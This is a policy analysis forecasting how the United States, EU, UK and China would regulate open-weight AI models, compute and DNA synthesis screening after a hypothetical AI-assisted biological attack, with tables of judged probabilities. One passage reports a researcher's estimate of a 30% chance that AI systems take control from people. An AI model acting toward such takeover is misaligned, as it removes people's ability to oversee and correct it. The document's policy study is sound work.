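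Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, says a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because people share parameters globally within minutes. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though criminals still get them, and that a ban would reach the American sites and cloud companies most people use. The comparison with images is closer, because images and model parameters are both files. It also shows a ban's limits, since those images still circulate after decades of police work. Taking down a dangerous model would make it harder to find and run, which might deter an impulsive amateur but would hardly hinder a patient group that had a copy.

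A ban on offering a model commercially has much firmer legal backing if the developer is Chinese. Under rules dating from a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from "foreign adversaries", and in June 2024 it used them to stop the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. The Treasury could also sanction a developer. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said sanctions were "on the table" over complaints unrelated to a biological attack.

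These powers rest on an emergency-powers statute that does not let the president regulate "informational materials". In 2020 judges relied partly on that exception to block a ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress later passed a law about TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. Courts might therefore block an order against a Chinese model, while a statute would be more likely to survive a challenge. The adversary rules don't apply to open-weight models from American developers.

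A ban on commercial use would disrupt a lot of ordinary business. In mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many different models, according to National Law Review. The ban might not affect the attacker, because someone running a private copy doesn't depend on a supplier.

The most far-reaching option is to criminalise possession of a model. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court refused to let states punish people for keeping obscene material at home, though *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for child sexual abuse images. A model that writes software and translates letters is unlikely to fall under that exception. Federal law already punishes anyone who holds a pathogen for use as a weapon, or who teaches someone to make a weapon of mass destruction intending that they use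 it in a crime. Congress often creates offences after attacks, so a narrow addition is plausible, such as supplying a modified model with intent to help make a weapon. Prosecutors would mostly use it against people already arrested for something else.

### Export controls and published files

Officials who wanted to avoid going through Congress would look at export controls, as they did in June. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Export controls can restrict the parameters themselves only before publication. After that, they have to restrict something scarcer, such as chips or large data centres.

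American export rules currently do not apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, because they exclude technology and software that the owner has made available to everyone. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, that required a licence to export anywhere in the world the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, however capable, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the controls therefore covered only a narrow class of models and left out most open development.

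In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in June 2026 Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that this was still the position. The government had stopped enforcing a published rule on closed models before it wrote a private letter about two of them.

The department could narrow the exclusion for published material without a new statute. It did this in 2020 with a rule that keeps certain computer files for making guns under export control even if somebody has posted them online. A similar rule for AI models could come within weeks of an attack, and opponents would quickly challenge it in court.

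Contributors to Just Security point out that even a valid rule would require a developer to check everyone who downloaded the model, which would end open access. They add that export controls do little about domestic misuse.

### Whether publication is worth the risk

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has published one of the few estimates of how many deaths releasing open-weight models could cause. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), he estimates that releasing models that could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where such models exist only behind good safeguards. This figure is an average over possible futures, and in most years the toll would be zero.

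Greenblatt's estimate comes mainly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks these models would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000, so reaching his total requires either deadlier pandemics or an increase nearer a third of a percentage point. He calls the figure quite uncertain, and it depends a lot on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows. Righetti's model has a similar weakness.

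Greenblatt does not think the ordinary economic gains from publication could justify such a cost, which he puts at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He still declines to campaign against publication, because he sees a roughly 30% chance that AI systems eventually take control from people and thinks open models reduce that risk by letting outside researchers study them and by drawing public attention. He wouldn't campaign for publication either. Most legislators don't share his view of AI takeover, and without it his calculation supports restriction.

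One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected people to use larger models over time. If the reader is right, a ban on only the most capable models would prevent little of the research Greenblatt wants to protect.

Defenders of publishing model weights also point to economic and security benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy and that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national output worldwide in the long run. Neither figure measures open-weight AI, and the paper acknowledges that direct evidence on it is limited. The security benefits are easier to see. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in in July, according to The Next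 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

The argument that open-weight models help defenders is weaker for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. Software can be patched overnight, but a better vaccine takes months to make and distribute, even with excellent AI.

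The strongest economic argument for open models is about competition. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that if customers abandon expensive closed models for free ones, they have decided that the extra capability isn't worth the price. It says the more plausible complaint about Chinese models concerns trade, and cites Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some of these companies have a clear commercial interest, since they sell the chips and cloud services on which such models run.

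The hardest objection to restriction to answer is that China would still supply open-weight models. Contributors to Just Security argue that simply shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never afford to build a leading model and will use whatever is available. If the United States imposed a ban alone, American developers would lose their influence and the dangerous capability would still be available.

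But Chinese developers may not keep publishing. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, describes a surprise export-control proposal that showed Beijing could cut off the supply of open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness against control. A commentator in Lawfare suspected in July that the American and Chinese governments, for their own reasons, would end the current run of powerful open releases. If so, an attack would speed up a change that was already likely, and American restrictions would look less futile.

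The US government's position on open-weight models has changed as its concerns have changed. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, reviewed for President Biden whether to restrict open models. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, did not rule them out for later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). MacCarthy writes that by the summer of 2026 some officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones.

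An attack would supply the evidence that the 2024 review found missing. It would also raise Greenblatt's estimate, because he thinks a widely reported incident could inspire imitators. If the model was Chinese, politicians worried about bioterrorism would find allies among those who already wanted to limit Chinese competition. Together they could restrict Chinese models and leave American ones alone. If the model was American, the two groups would disagree. The companies behind the industry letter would then be defending a domestic product linked to deaths, and they would probably offer DNA screening as the alternative. Greenblatt's views partly support that alternative, since he believes much better screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. He also thinks developers could cut the risk perhaps two- or threefold by leaving troublesome virology data out of training.

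### Three controls on computing

Computing power is easier to regulate than a model file because chips are physical, expensive and made by few firms. Governments have tried customer checks for cloud services, reporting rules for large training runs and limits on chip exports. They designed all three with foreign rivals or future models in mind, and American policy on each has been unstable.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The rule would not have covered American customers. The Biden administration left office without finishing it, and no general federal duty of this kind appears to be in force. Officials could revive the proposal, and the pending bill on remote access that Mayer Brown describes would give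 them firmer power over foreign users.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no federal replacement appears to exist. The biological threshold was more relevant to a biological attack, because biological design tools take far less computation to train than chatbots. A president could restore the reporting requirements by executive order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law on which they relied.

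Of the three, only chip export controls have real force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The January 2025 rule would have extended licensing to buyers in every country, but the administration abandoned it. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the rules, particularly those aimed at China, have swung from one extreme to the other over five years. In June 2026, ChinaTalk's notes described an emergency patch for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries. They also described a gap involving chip foundries that was still wide open.

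### A trillion-parameter model on one server

Training a model takes a vast amount of computing once. Running it takes far less, and for a single user the main limit is often memory. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K2, which the Chinese firm Moonshot published in 2025. A user can store each parameter in half a byte, at some cost in accuracy:

> 1.05 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 525 billion bytes, or 525 gigabytes

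A standard server holds eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so the model fits with 115 gigabytes left for answering questions. Stored at the more usual two bytes per parameter, it would need 2,100 gigabytes and four such servers. Universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies own machines like these, and cloud firms rent them by the hour.

The 2023 order required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. A chip of this kind performs about 10^15, so a cluster would need around 100,000 of them to qualify. An eight-chip server has 1/12,500 of that capacity. Running at full speed without a break, it would take about 400 years to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations.

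A threshold low enough to cover a single server would also cover an enormous number of harmless owners, and the government would have to find the attacker among them. Many biological design tools are even smaller and run on a single chip. Chip export controls fail here too, because an attacker in the United States isn't importing anything and one abroad needs only eight chips, when whole data centres use tens of thousands.

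Customer checks would work somewhat better than the other two, because a duty to verify identity can apply to any rental, however small. The cloud company would know who had rented the server but usually not what the customer did with it, and most customers who run open-weight models are doing ordinary work. The checks would be most useful after an attack, when investigators could see whether and when a suspect had rented AI hardware and compare the dates with his DNA orders. The rental records would not help if the suspect had used a machine he already had access to.

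### Controls that might pass anyway

Legislators have passed poorly fitting rules before, and some of these controls have advantages unrelated to the attacker. Rules requiring customer checks and training reports have already been drafted. They would apply to a few dozen rich companies, several of which could comply cheaply, and they would let officials say that they were watching the industry. Officials could also truthfully defend them as protection against the next attack. From a report of a training run, the government can learn that a more dangerous model is coming in time to test it or persuade its developer not to publish it.

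Chip controls are politically attractive. If the model used in the attack was Chinese, tighter limits on the country's computing power would look like punishment and would slow China's training of new models, but they would do nothing about the one already published. Supporters of the controls would presumably have wanted them tightened anyway.

The estimates below are judgements, made in the same way as those for screening and licensing, with an allowance for likely lawsuits. The contained case involves a closed model, so the third column of figures covers the same case but supposes that the attacker used a Chinese open-weight model. Each cell gives the chance within one year, then within three years.

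| Federal measure | No attack | Contained case | Contained case with a Chinese open-weight model | Pandemic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order or law bars American firms from hosting or offering a Chinese open-weight model | 8% / 20% | 12% / 27% | 45% / 60% | 25% / 50% |
| Rule or law restricts publication of models above a capability threshold | 1% / 4% | 4% / 14% | 10% / 25% | 4% / 20% |
| Possession of a listed model becomes a crime | Under 1% / under 1% | Under 1% / 1% | 2% / 5% | 1% / 4% |
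| Binding customer checks for cloud services | 5% / 20% | 20% / 40% | 30% / 50% | 12% / 40% |
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs | 7% / 25% | 30% / 50% | 25% / 45% | 12% / 40% |

The first row excludes bans that cover only government devices, and the second excludes export rules that still exempt published models. An order counts even if a judge later blocks it.

The first row has the highest figures because officials already have a usable power, the target is foreign, and hosting firms would have little desire to fight. The one-year figure is lower for the pandemic case because investigators would need months to show that a model had helped. Restrictions on publication have low figures even after an attack with an open-weight model. The government would have to set a measurable threshold and defend the restrictions in court, and they would bind American developers first, which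 opponents of regulation already warn about.

Mandatory reporting is slightly less likely after an attack with a Chinese open-weight model than after one with a closed American model, because Chinese developers would not file the reports. Much of the three-year probability of mandatory reporting comes from the chance that a new president restores Biden's order in 2029, which could happen without an attack. The table omits chip export controls because the Commerce Department revises them almost every year, so even a sharp tightening after an attack would be hard to attribute to the attack.

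## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China would respond

If attackers used an American model, the United States would have the most power to respond, because it can give orders to the developer. Other governments would have to use the laws and expertise they already had. The European Union has the most detailed legal powers over AI models but uses them slowly. The United Kingdom has one of the world's most capable teams for testing models but almost no legal power to block a model. China can give orders to its own companies within days, though few of its published AI rules concern biological weapons.

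In the contained case, all three would at first be outside observers, because both the victims and the developer would be American. In the pandemic case, all three would have mass deaths at home, and the developer would be in China.

### What the European Commission can do to a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls an instruction to withdraw a model a "request", but the Commission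 can fine a developer that ignores it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*).

In its published answers to developers' questions, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use formal powers if these fail. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a formal case can also end in a settlement, in which the developer offers commitments to deal with a risk and the Commission makes them legally binding and closes the case. Companies often settle EU competition cases this way.

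After an attack that killed thousands, a developer would offer almost any commitment the European Commission wanted, including blocking biology questions. The Commission might therefore get a dangerous model off the European market without issuing a formal order.

National authorities can move faster than the Commission. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy until 28 April. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within days of its surge in popularity. Neither case concerned weapons, but a regulator could use the same privacy powers to act quickly after an attack, and the first European order could easily come from Italy.

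### Biological risks and open-weight models under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

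One of the four systemic risks the code names is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This risk includes models that make such an attack much easier for people who could not otherwise manage it, and models that would let an attacker do much more harm. It covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it. A developer that has signed the code must report within ten days of learning that its model may have contributed to a person's death. In the contained case, the developer's report could reach Brussels before American investigators had announced anything.

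The Act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code recommends the same core safety measures before release for open and closed models. For open models, it puts more weight on safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

This approach has several weaknesses in the pandemic case:

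- By common estimates, training DeepSeek-V3, one of the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025, took only about a third of the computing that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can add a model to the category itself, but it would have to do so before the attack for the stricter duties to help.
- Developers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
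- Someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the makers of "uncensored" copies escape.
- Signing the code is optional. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

A recall order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission would probably issue one anyway, at least against the developer's own chatbot, because it would be the strongest measure available without a new law.

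### The proposed European rules on DNA orders

The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025), a bill mostly about helping the biotechnology industry grow, would require DNA sellers to check their customers. Sellers could supply "biotechnology products of concern", listed in an annex, only to customers with a legitimate need. For each sale, they would have to check the customer's identity, employer and intended use. They could skip most of this for a customer they had checked in the past five years whose orders had not changed much.

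Sellers would have to refuse suspicious orders and report them to a national contact point within 24 hours. The bill's warning signs include delivery to a home address, unusual secrecy and paying for an institutional purchase with a personal credit card. Sellers would keep records for three years, compared with at least eight under the White House policy. Benchtop synthesisers would need built-in screening, and inspectors could make test purchases. National authorities could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, a higher percentage than an AI developer risks under the AI Act.

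The European bill goes further than the main American one, the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, by also covering exports and any gifts or sales by non-commercial suppliers, such as one university laboratory supplying another.

The bill also partly covers biological design tools, most of which fall outside the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models because they do only one kind of task. It would set up a group of up to 25 experts who could formally alert the Commission and member states to a dangerous biological model. The governments would then have to take "appropriate measures", which the bill doesn't specify. The clause that triggers these measures also refers to the wrong paragraph, one about encouraging dialogue between scientists and industry. That error is easy to fix, but the alert would still carry no power to withdraw a tool.

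The regulation, which contains the customer checks, was still some way from becoming law in late 2026. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported an agreement in June on a companion directive, which covers modified micro-organisms and human organs, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία*. An Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating the package on 7 October. Every party welcomed its aims, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), but the Austrian states objected in a joint statement to giving the Commission ever more powers.

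### How fast Europe legislates after an attack

Five days after gunmen killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the European Commission proposed tighter rules on firearms, most of which it had already been preparing. The EU adopted them 18 months later, and countries had until September 2018 to apply most of them. The closest precedent for DNA screening, the EU's restrictions on the sale of chemicals used in homemade explosives, took much longer. The EU adopted them in January 2013, seven and a half years after attackers used such explosives in the London bombings of July 2005. The Biotech Act's system for reporting suspicious transactions within 24 hours closely resembles the current version of those rules.

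DNA rules should come sooner than the explosives rules did, because a complete text already exists. After an attack, the European Parliament could use its urgent procedure, and legislators could split the biosecurity chapter from the rest of the bill so that arguments about drug patents didn't delay it. The chapter would still need the support of a majority of governments, and several of them would ask why deaths in America justified giving the EU new powers.

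In the contained case, the Commission would probably demand documents from the developer in the first week and announce a settlement within a few months. It would then press for the Biotech Act. In the pandemic case, health ministers would dominate the first months, as they did in 2020. National bans on the Chinese developer's chatbot would probably come before any Commission decision, and a proposal to tighten the AI Act for open-weight models would follow in the second year.

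### The United Kingdom's expertise and missing powers

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests leading models before and after release, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No law lets it compel a developer to hand over a model. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talented staff.

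*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as Britain's link to the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, and says it must be cautious as calls for regulation grow. Ministers may worry that threatening American developers with penalties would make them share less. An attack could also embarrass the government if the institute had tested the attacker's model before release. Journalists would ask why it had raised no alarm, even though the institute does not certify models and could not have blocked the release.

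The UK government had introduced no bill on frontier AI by November 2026, although two parliamentary committees had asked for one. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including no legal right to inspect models, no power to stop them, and weak safeguards for models whose release is irreversible.

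The second committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to pause risky training, delay or ban a model's release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, so its report doesn't only reflect the opposition's views. Ministers don't have to accept the report, but after an attack they could draw on its list of powers to write a bill.

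The UK government's announcements have leaned towards spending. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) introduced a package of measures on 12 October. According to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), the package included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Less than two weeks later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £100 million of that is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and another £120 million will go to the AI Security Institute.

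Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that the remaining £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the government's own contribution. A British minister who suspended one of those companies' models would therefore also disrupt the country's new biodefence programme.

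### British plans to make screening mandatory

Britain has moved further on DNA orders than on AI models. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but it is only advice. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The options included amending existing legislation to require suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities, and introducing new legislation on biological weapons. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI firms and universities that hold large genome datasets, a step that American screening proposals don't include.

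A cost-benefit study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, supports the case for a law. It found that every £1 spent on screening would avert £3.50 in losses, according to ChinaTalk. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a minister told Parliament that officials had invited the think tank to present the study to them. The estimate must depend heavily on how likely a large attack is without screening, which nobody knows. After a real attack, few legislators would dispute the study's assumption about that likelihood.

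Britain can legislate quickly when the government wants to. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. In December 2001, 71 days after officials confirmed the first anthrax case in Florida, it passed a terrorism act that made laboratories tell the Home Office which dangerous pathogens they held. Nobody had sent anthrax through the British post, and the attacks of 11 September were the main reason for the act, but it shows that an attack in America can lead to pathogen rules in Britain within three months.

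Emergency powers would help less. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare in the United Kingdom. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Ministers didn't use these powers even for COVID-19. In the contained case, they would struggle to argue that an attack in America, whose perpetrators were already in custody, threatened such damage in the United Kingdom.

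In the contained case, Britain would probably first ask the institute to help American investigators and the developer. A screening bill would come next, followed by a wider AI bill if Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whom The Star describes as more hawkish on AI, took up the committee's proposals. In the pandemic case, emergency health laws would come first. The screening bill would still be the most likely of these measures to pass, for the same reasons as in Congress.

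### China's rules for AI services and for biology

China regulates chatbots mainly through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service and can have foreign services blocked. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures cover open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

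The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer that only published a model file for download could argue that it was exempt. But the large open-weight developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, also run chatbots in China, which gives the regulator plenty of leverage over them.

Chinese officials have recognised the biological risk. In September 2025 a national standards committee, under the CAC's guidance, issued a non-binding governance framework that lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models score about as well as Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but have much weaker safeguards.

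China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, would matter more for DNA orders. Article 39 requires organisations that buy equipment or biological agents on a control list to register the purchase and report it to the authorities, and bars individuals from buying or holding these items. Article 62 requires ministries to list and supervise organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that could be used for bioterrorism. Neither article mentions screening DNA orders, but ministries could regulate a large part of the trade without a new law by adding certain sequences or synthesisers to the lists.

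About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis firms are in China, by ChinaTalk's count. Their share of the DNA produced may be quite different, because the count weights small and large firms equally. China has no mandatory national screening, but two of its largest suppliers, BGI and GenScript, belong to an international industry group whose members commit to checking both sequences and customers. According to the same article, firms with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily, so most of the danger comes from the remaining 20%.

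ChinaTalk also argues that screening would be easier in China than elsewhere, because verifying customers is the hardest part and China already checks the identity of most of its population. This is plausible for domestic buyers, but a Chinese supplier would have no such advantage with a buyer in Brazil. Hopkins suggests that American rules on market access could lead foreign suppliers to screen because they want American customers. That would work for a large exporter such as GenScript, but much less well for a firm that sells only at home.

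### How Beijing would act

The Chinese government can restrict a domestic company without waiting for a court. In July 2021 the CAC had the ride-hailing firm Didi's app removed from app stores four days after the company listed its shares in New York. China also acted quickly after the COVID-19 outbreak. On 24 February 2020, 55 days after officials in Wuhan reported the first cluster of pneumonia, the national legislature's standing committee banned the trade and eating of wild land animals. The Biosecurity Law passed 291 days after the Wuhan report, but China too was passing a bill it already had, since legislators had started reading a draft in October 2019, two months before the outbreak.

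In the contained case, Chinese regulators would have no American model to suspend, because the main American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. They could cite the attack as proof that American AI is unsafe. They would probably also tell Chinese companies to check how their chatbots handle questions about pathogens, and the companies would comply quickly, since a warning from the CAC threatens their whole business.

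The pandemic case is much more awkward for Beijing because a new rule about open-weight models might look like an admission that a Chinese model had helped kill millions of people. Officials would have reason to reject the accusation in public but tell developers in private to stop publishing their strongest models. A mandatory screening rule would be easier to announce because Beijing could present it as ordinary disease prevention.

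This secrecy makes forecasts of China's response hard to score. Counting only published rules would miss a private instruction, but outsiders could see whether Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot kept releasing model files. If all three stopped within a few months of each other, a government instruction would be the most likely explanation, though they could also have stopped for commercial reasons.

### Estimates for the three governments

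The estimates below follow the same method as those for the United States and assume an attack in early 2027. Each cell gives the chance within one year of the attack, then within three years. Legislation counts as adopted even if its duties take effect later. For China, only published rules count.

| Measure | No attack | Contained case | Pandemic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: the Commission formally restricts, withdraws or recalls a general-purpose model | 2% / 8% | 6% / 15% | 10% / 30% |
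| EU: binding customer checks for synthetic DNA adopted | 35% / 85% | 50% / 92% | 40% / 90% |
| UK: mandatory synthesis screening adopted | 20% / 55% | 45% / 75% | 40% / 80% |
| UK: statutory power to stop an AI model adopted | 8% / 35% | 30% / 60% | 20% / 55% |
| China: binding national rule on screening DNA orders | 8% / 30% | 15% / 40% | 25% / 60% |
| China: binding rule restricting publication of powerful open-weight models | 8% / 25% | 10% / 28% | 15% / 40% |

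An attack would barely change the three-year estimate for EU screening, because the bill would probably pass anyway. It would make the most difference in Britain, where a government with a working majority could pass a law quickly but has not yet had a strong enough reason to. The estimate for a formal Commission measure is low in the contained case because the developer would probably settle first. The Chinese estimates are the least certain, because Chinese legislators and ministries discuss much less in public.

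### The four governments compared

| | Likely speed | Legal basis | Preferred target |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An order against a closed American model within days of identifying it; eight months or more for a major statute | Export-control letters; new laws for most other measures | Individual companies, Chinese models and DNA suppliers |
| European Union | National blocks within days or weeks; Commission settlements within months; new laws in a year or more | AI Act and data-protection law; Biotech Act once adopted | Developers of the largest models, then DNA suppliers |
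| United Kingdom | Requests to firms within days; an act within weeks or months if ministers want one | Almost none for AI models; emergency powers if the danger is in Britain | DNA suppliers, then developers |
| China | Orders to domestic firms within days, often unpublished; formal rules within months | AI service rules, Biosecurity Law and wide official discretion | Domestic chatbots, laboratories and public information about the attack |

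The EU's powers apply in principle to any developer that sells there, so the EU, unlike the UK, has a say over foreign models. China is the only one of the four that could stop the leading Chinese developers from publishing their next models.

### If the attack fell on another country's soil

If the contained case happened in Europe, with the same American model, the government of the country attacked would act first. It would declare an emergency and might block the chatbot within days on privacy or public-security grounds. The Commission would find it much easier to justify a formal withdrawal of the model, and the probability of one within a year might rise from 6% to about 20%. However, investigators would probably take longer to establish AI's role, because the chat logs would be in the United States. Britain might establish the facts sooner than France or Germany, because an agreement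 in force since October 2022 lets its police request such data directly from American companies.

The US Commerce Department's export powers would fit an attack in Europe better than one in the United States, because the attackers would be foreigners abroad. The department could cut off foreign users and leave Americans connected, if the developer could tell them apart. European hospitals and companies would then lose access to the model because of an attack on Europe. Congress would feel less pressure to act than after an attack at home, and the chance of a US screening law within a year might fall from about 45% to 30%.

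An attack in the United Kingdom would allow the government to use its emergency powers, and Parliament would probably pass a screening act within a few months. If an attack killed thousands of people in China, the Chinese government would restrict domestic chatbots and laboratories almost immediately, and other governments might learn little about whether AI had helped. If the attacker had used an American model through a foreign account, the Chinese government would have a strong incentive to publish the evidence, and the US government would have to decide whether to believe it.

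The weakest response would probably follow an attack in a poor country without much influence over AI companies. Congress added no pathogen controls after the West African Ebola epidemic, and the New Delhi car bomb led to no restriction on ChatGPT. The developer's government could act, but its voters would not have been attacked. The developer might still withdraw the model voluntarily, for fear that the next attack would be in its own country.

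## Agreement and conflict between states after an attack

National rules leave gaps, such as unscreened DNA orders from abroad and AI models published in other countries, and closing them would take international action. Several international bodies already deal with biological weapons and epidemics, but none can force a major power to open its laboratories, and none was set up with AI models in mind.

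### What the existing bodies can do

Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. It has no inspectors, only a support office of about four people in Geneva. A member that suspects another can call a consultative meeting or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first complaint to the Council in 2022, alleging American weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and only China voted with it.

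| Body | What it could do after an attack | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hold a consultative meeting; pass a complaint to the Security Council | Any of the Council's five permanent members, by veto |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Send experts to establish whether anyone used a biological weapon | The country where it happened, by refusing entry |
| Security Council, including its Resolution 1540 | Impose duties on every state, or sanctions on particular ones | Any permanent member, by veto |
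| World Health Organization (WHO) | Declare an emergency, share data, advise governments | A government that withholds data or refuses entry |
| Australia Group | Agree on goods that need an export licence | Any participant, because it works by consensus |

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is the nearest thing to an inspectorate for biological attacks. Any UN member can request an investigation, and the Secretary-General can send a team without asking the Security Council. All its investigations so far have concerned chemical weapons. In 2013 a team already in Damascus confirmed within 26 days that a nearby suburb had been attacked with sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to identify the attacker.

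The WHO's members must report unusual health events whatever the cause, but the organisation cannot inspect anything without the government's permission. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. The Australia Group is an informal group of about 40 governments, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its export-control lists already cover dangerous pathogens, some DNA synthesisers and software for running them, so members could add goods quickly. China and Russia are not members.

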